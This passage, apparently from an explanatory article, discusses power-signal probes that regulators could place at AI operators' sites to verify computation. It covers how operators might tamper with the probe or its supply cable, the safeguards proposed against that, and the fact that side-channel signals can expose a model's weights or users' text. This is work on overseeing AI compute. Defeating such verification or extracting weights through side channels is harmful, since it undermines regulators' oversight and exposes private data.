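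Both studies assume that the operator can't interfere with the probe, but it would sit inside the operator's building, so someone would have to protect it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site, and Baker and colleagues suggest using security cameras to guard verification equipment. The supply cable would need protection too, because any other device that drew power through the clamped wires would alter the signal.

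Operators may object to such a fast sensor because it could reveal private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover a neural network's architecture and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A slower sensor might reveal less, and their test with thinned recordings suggests that it would lose little accuracy.
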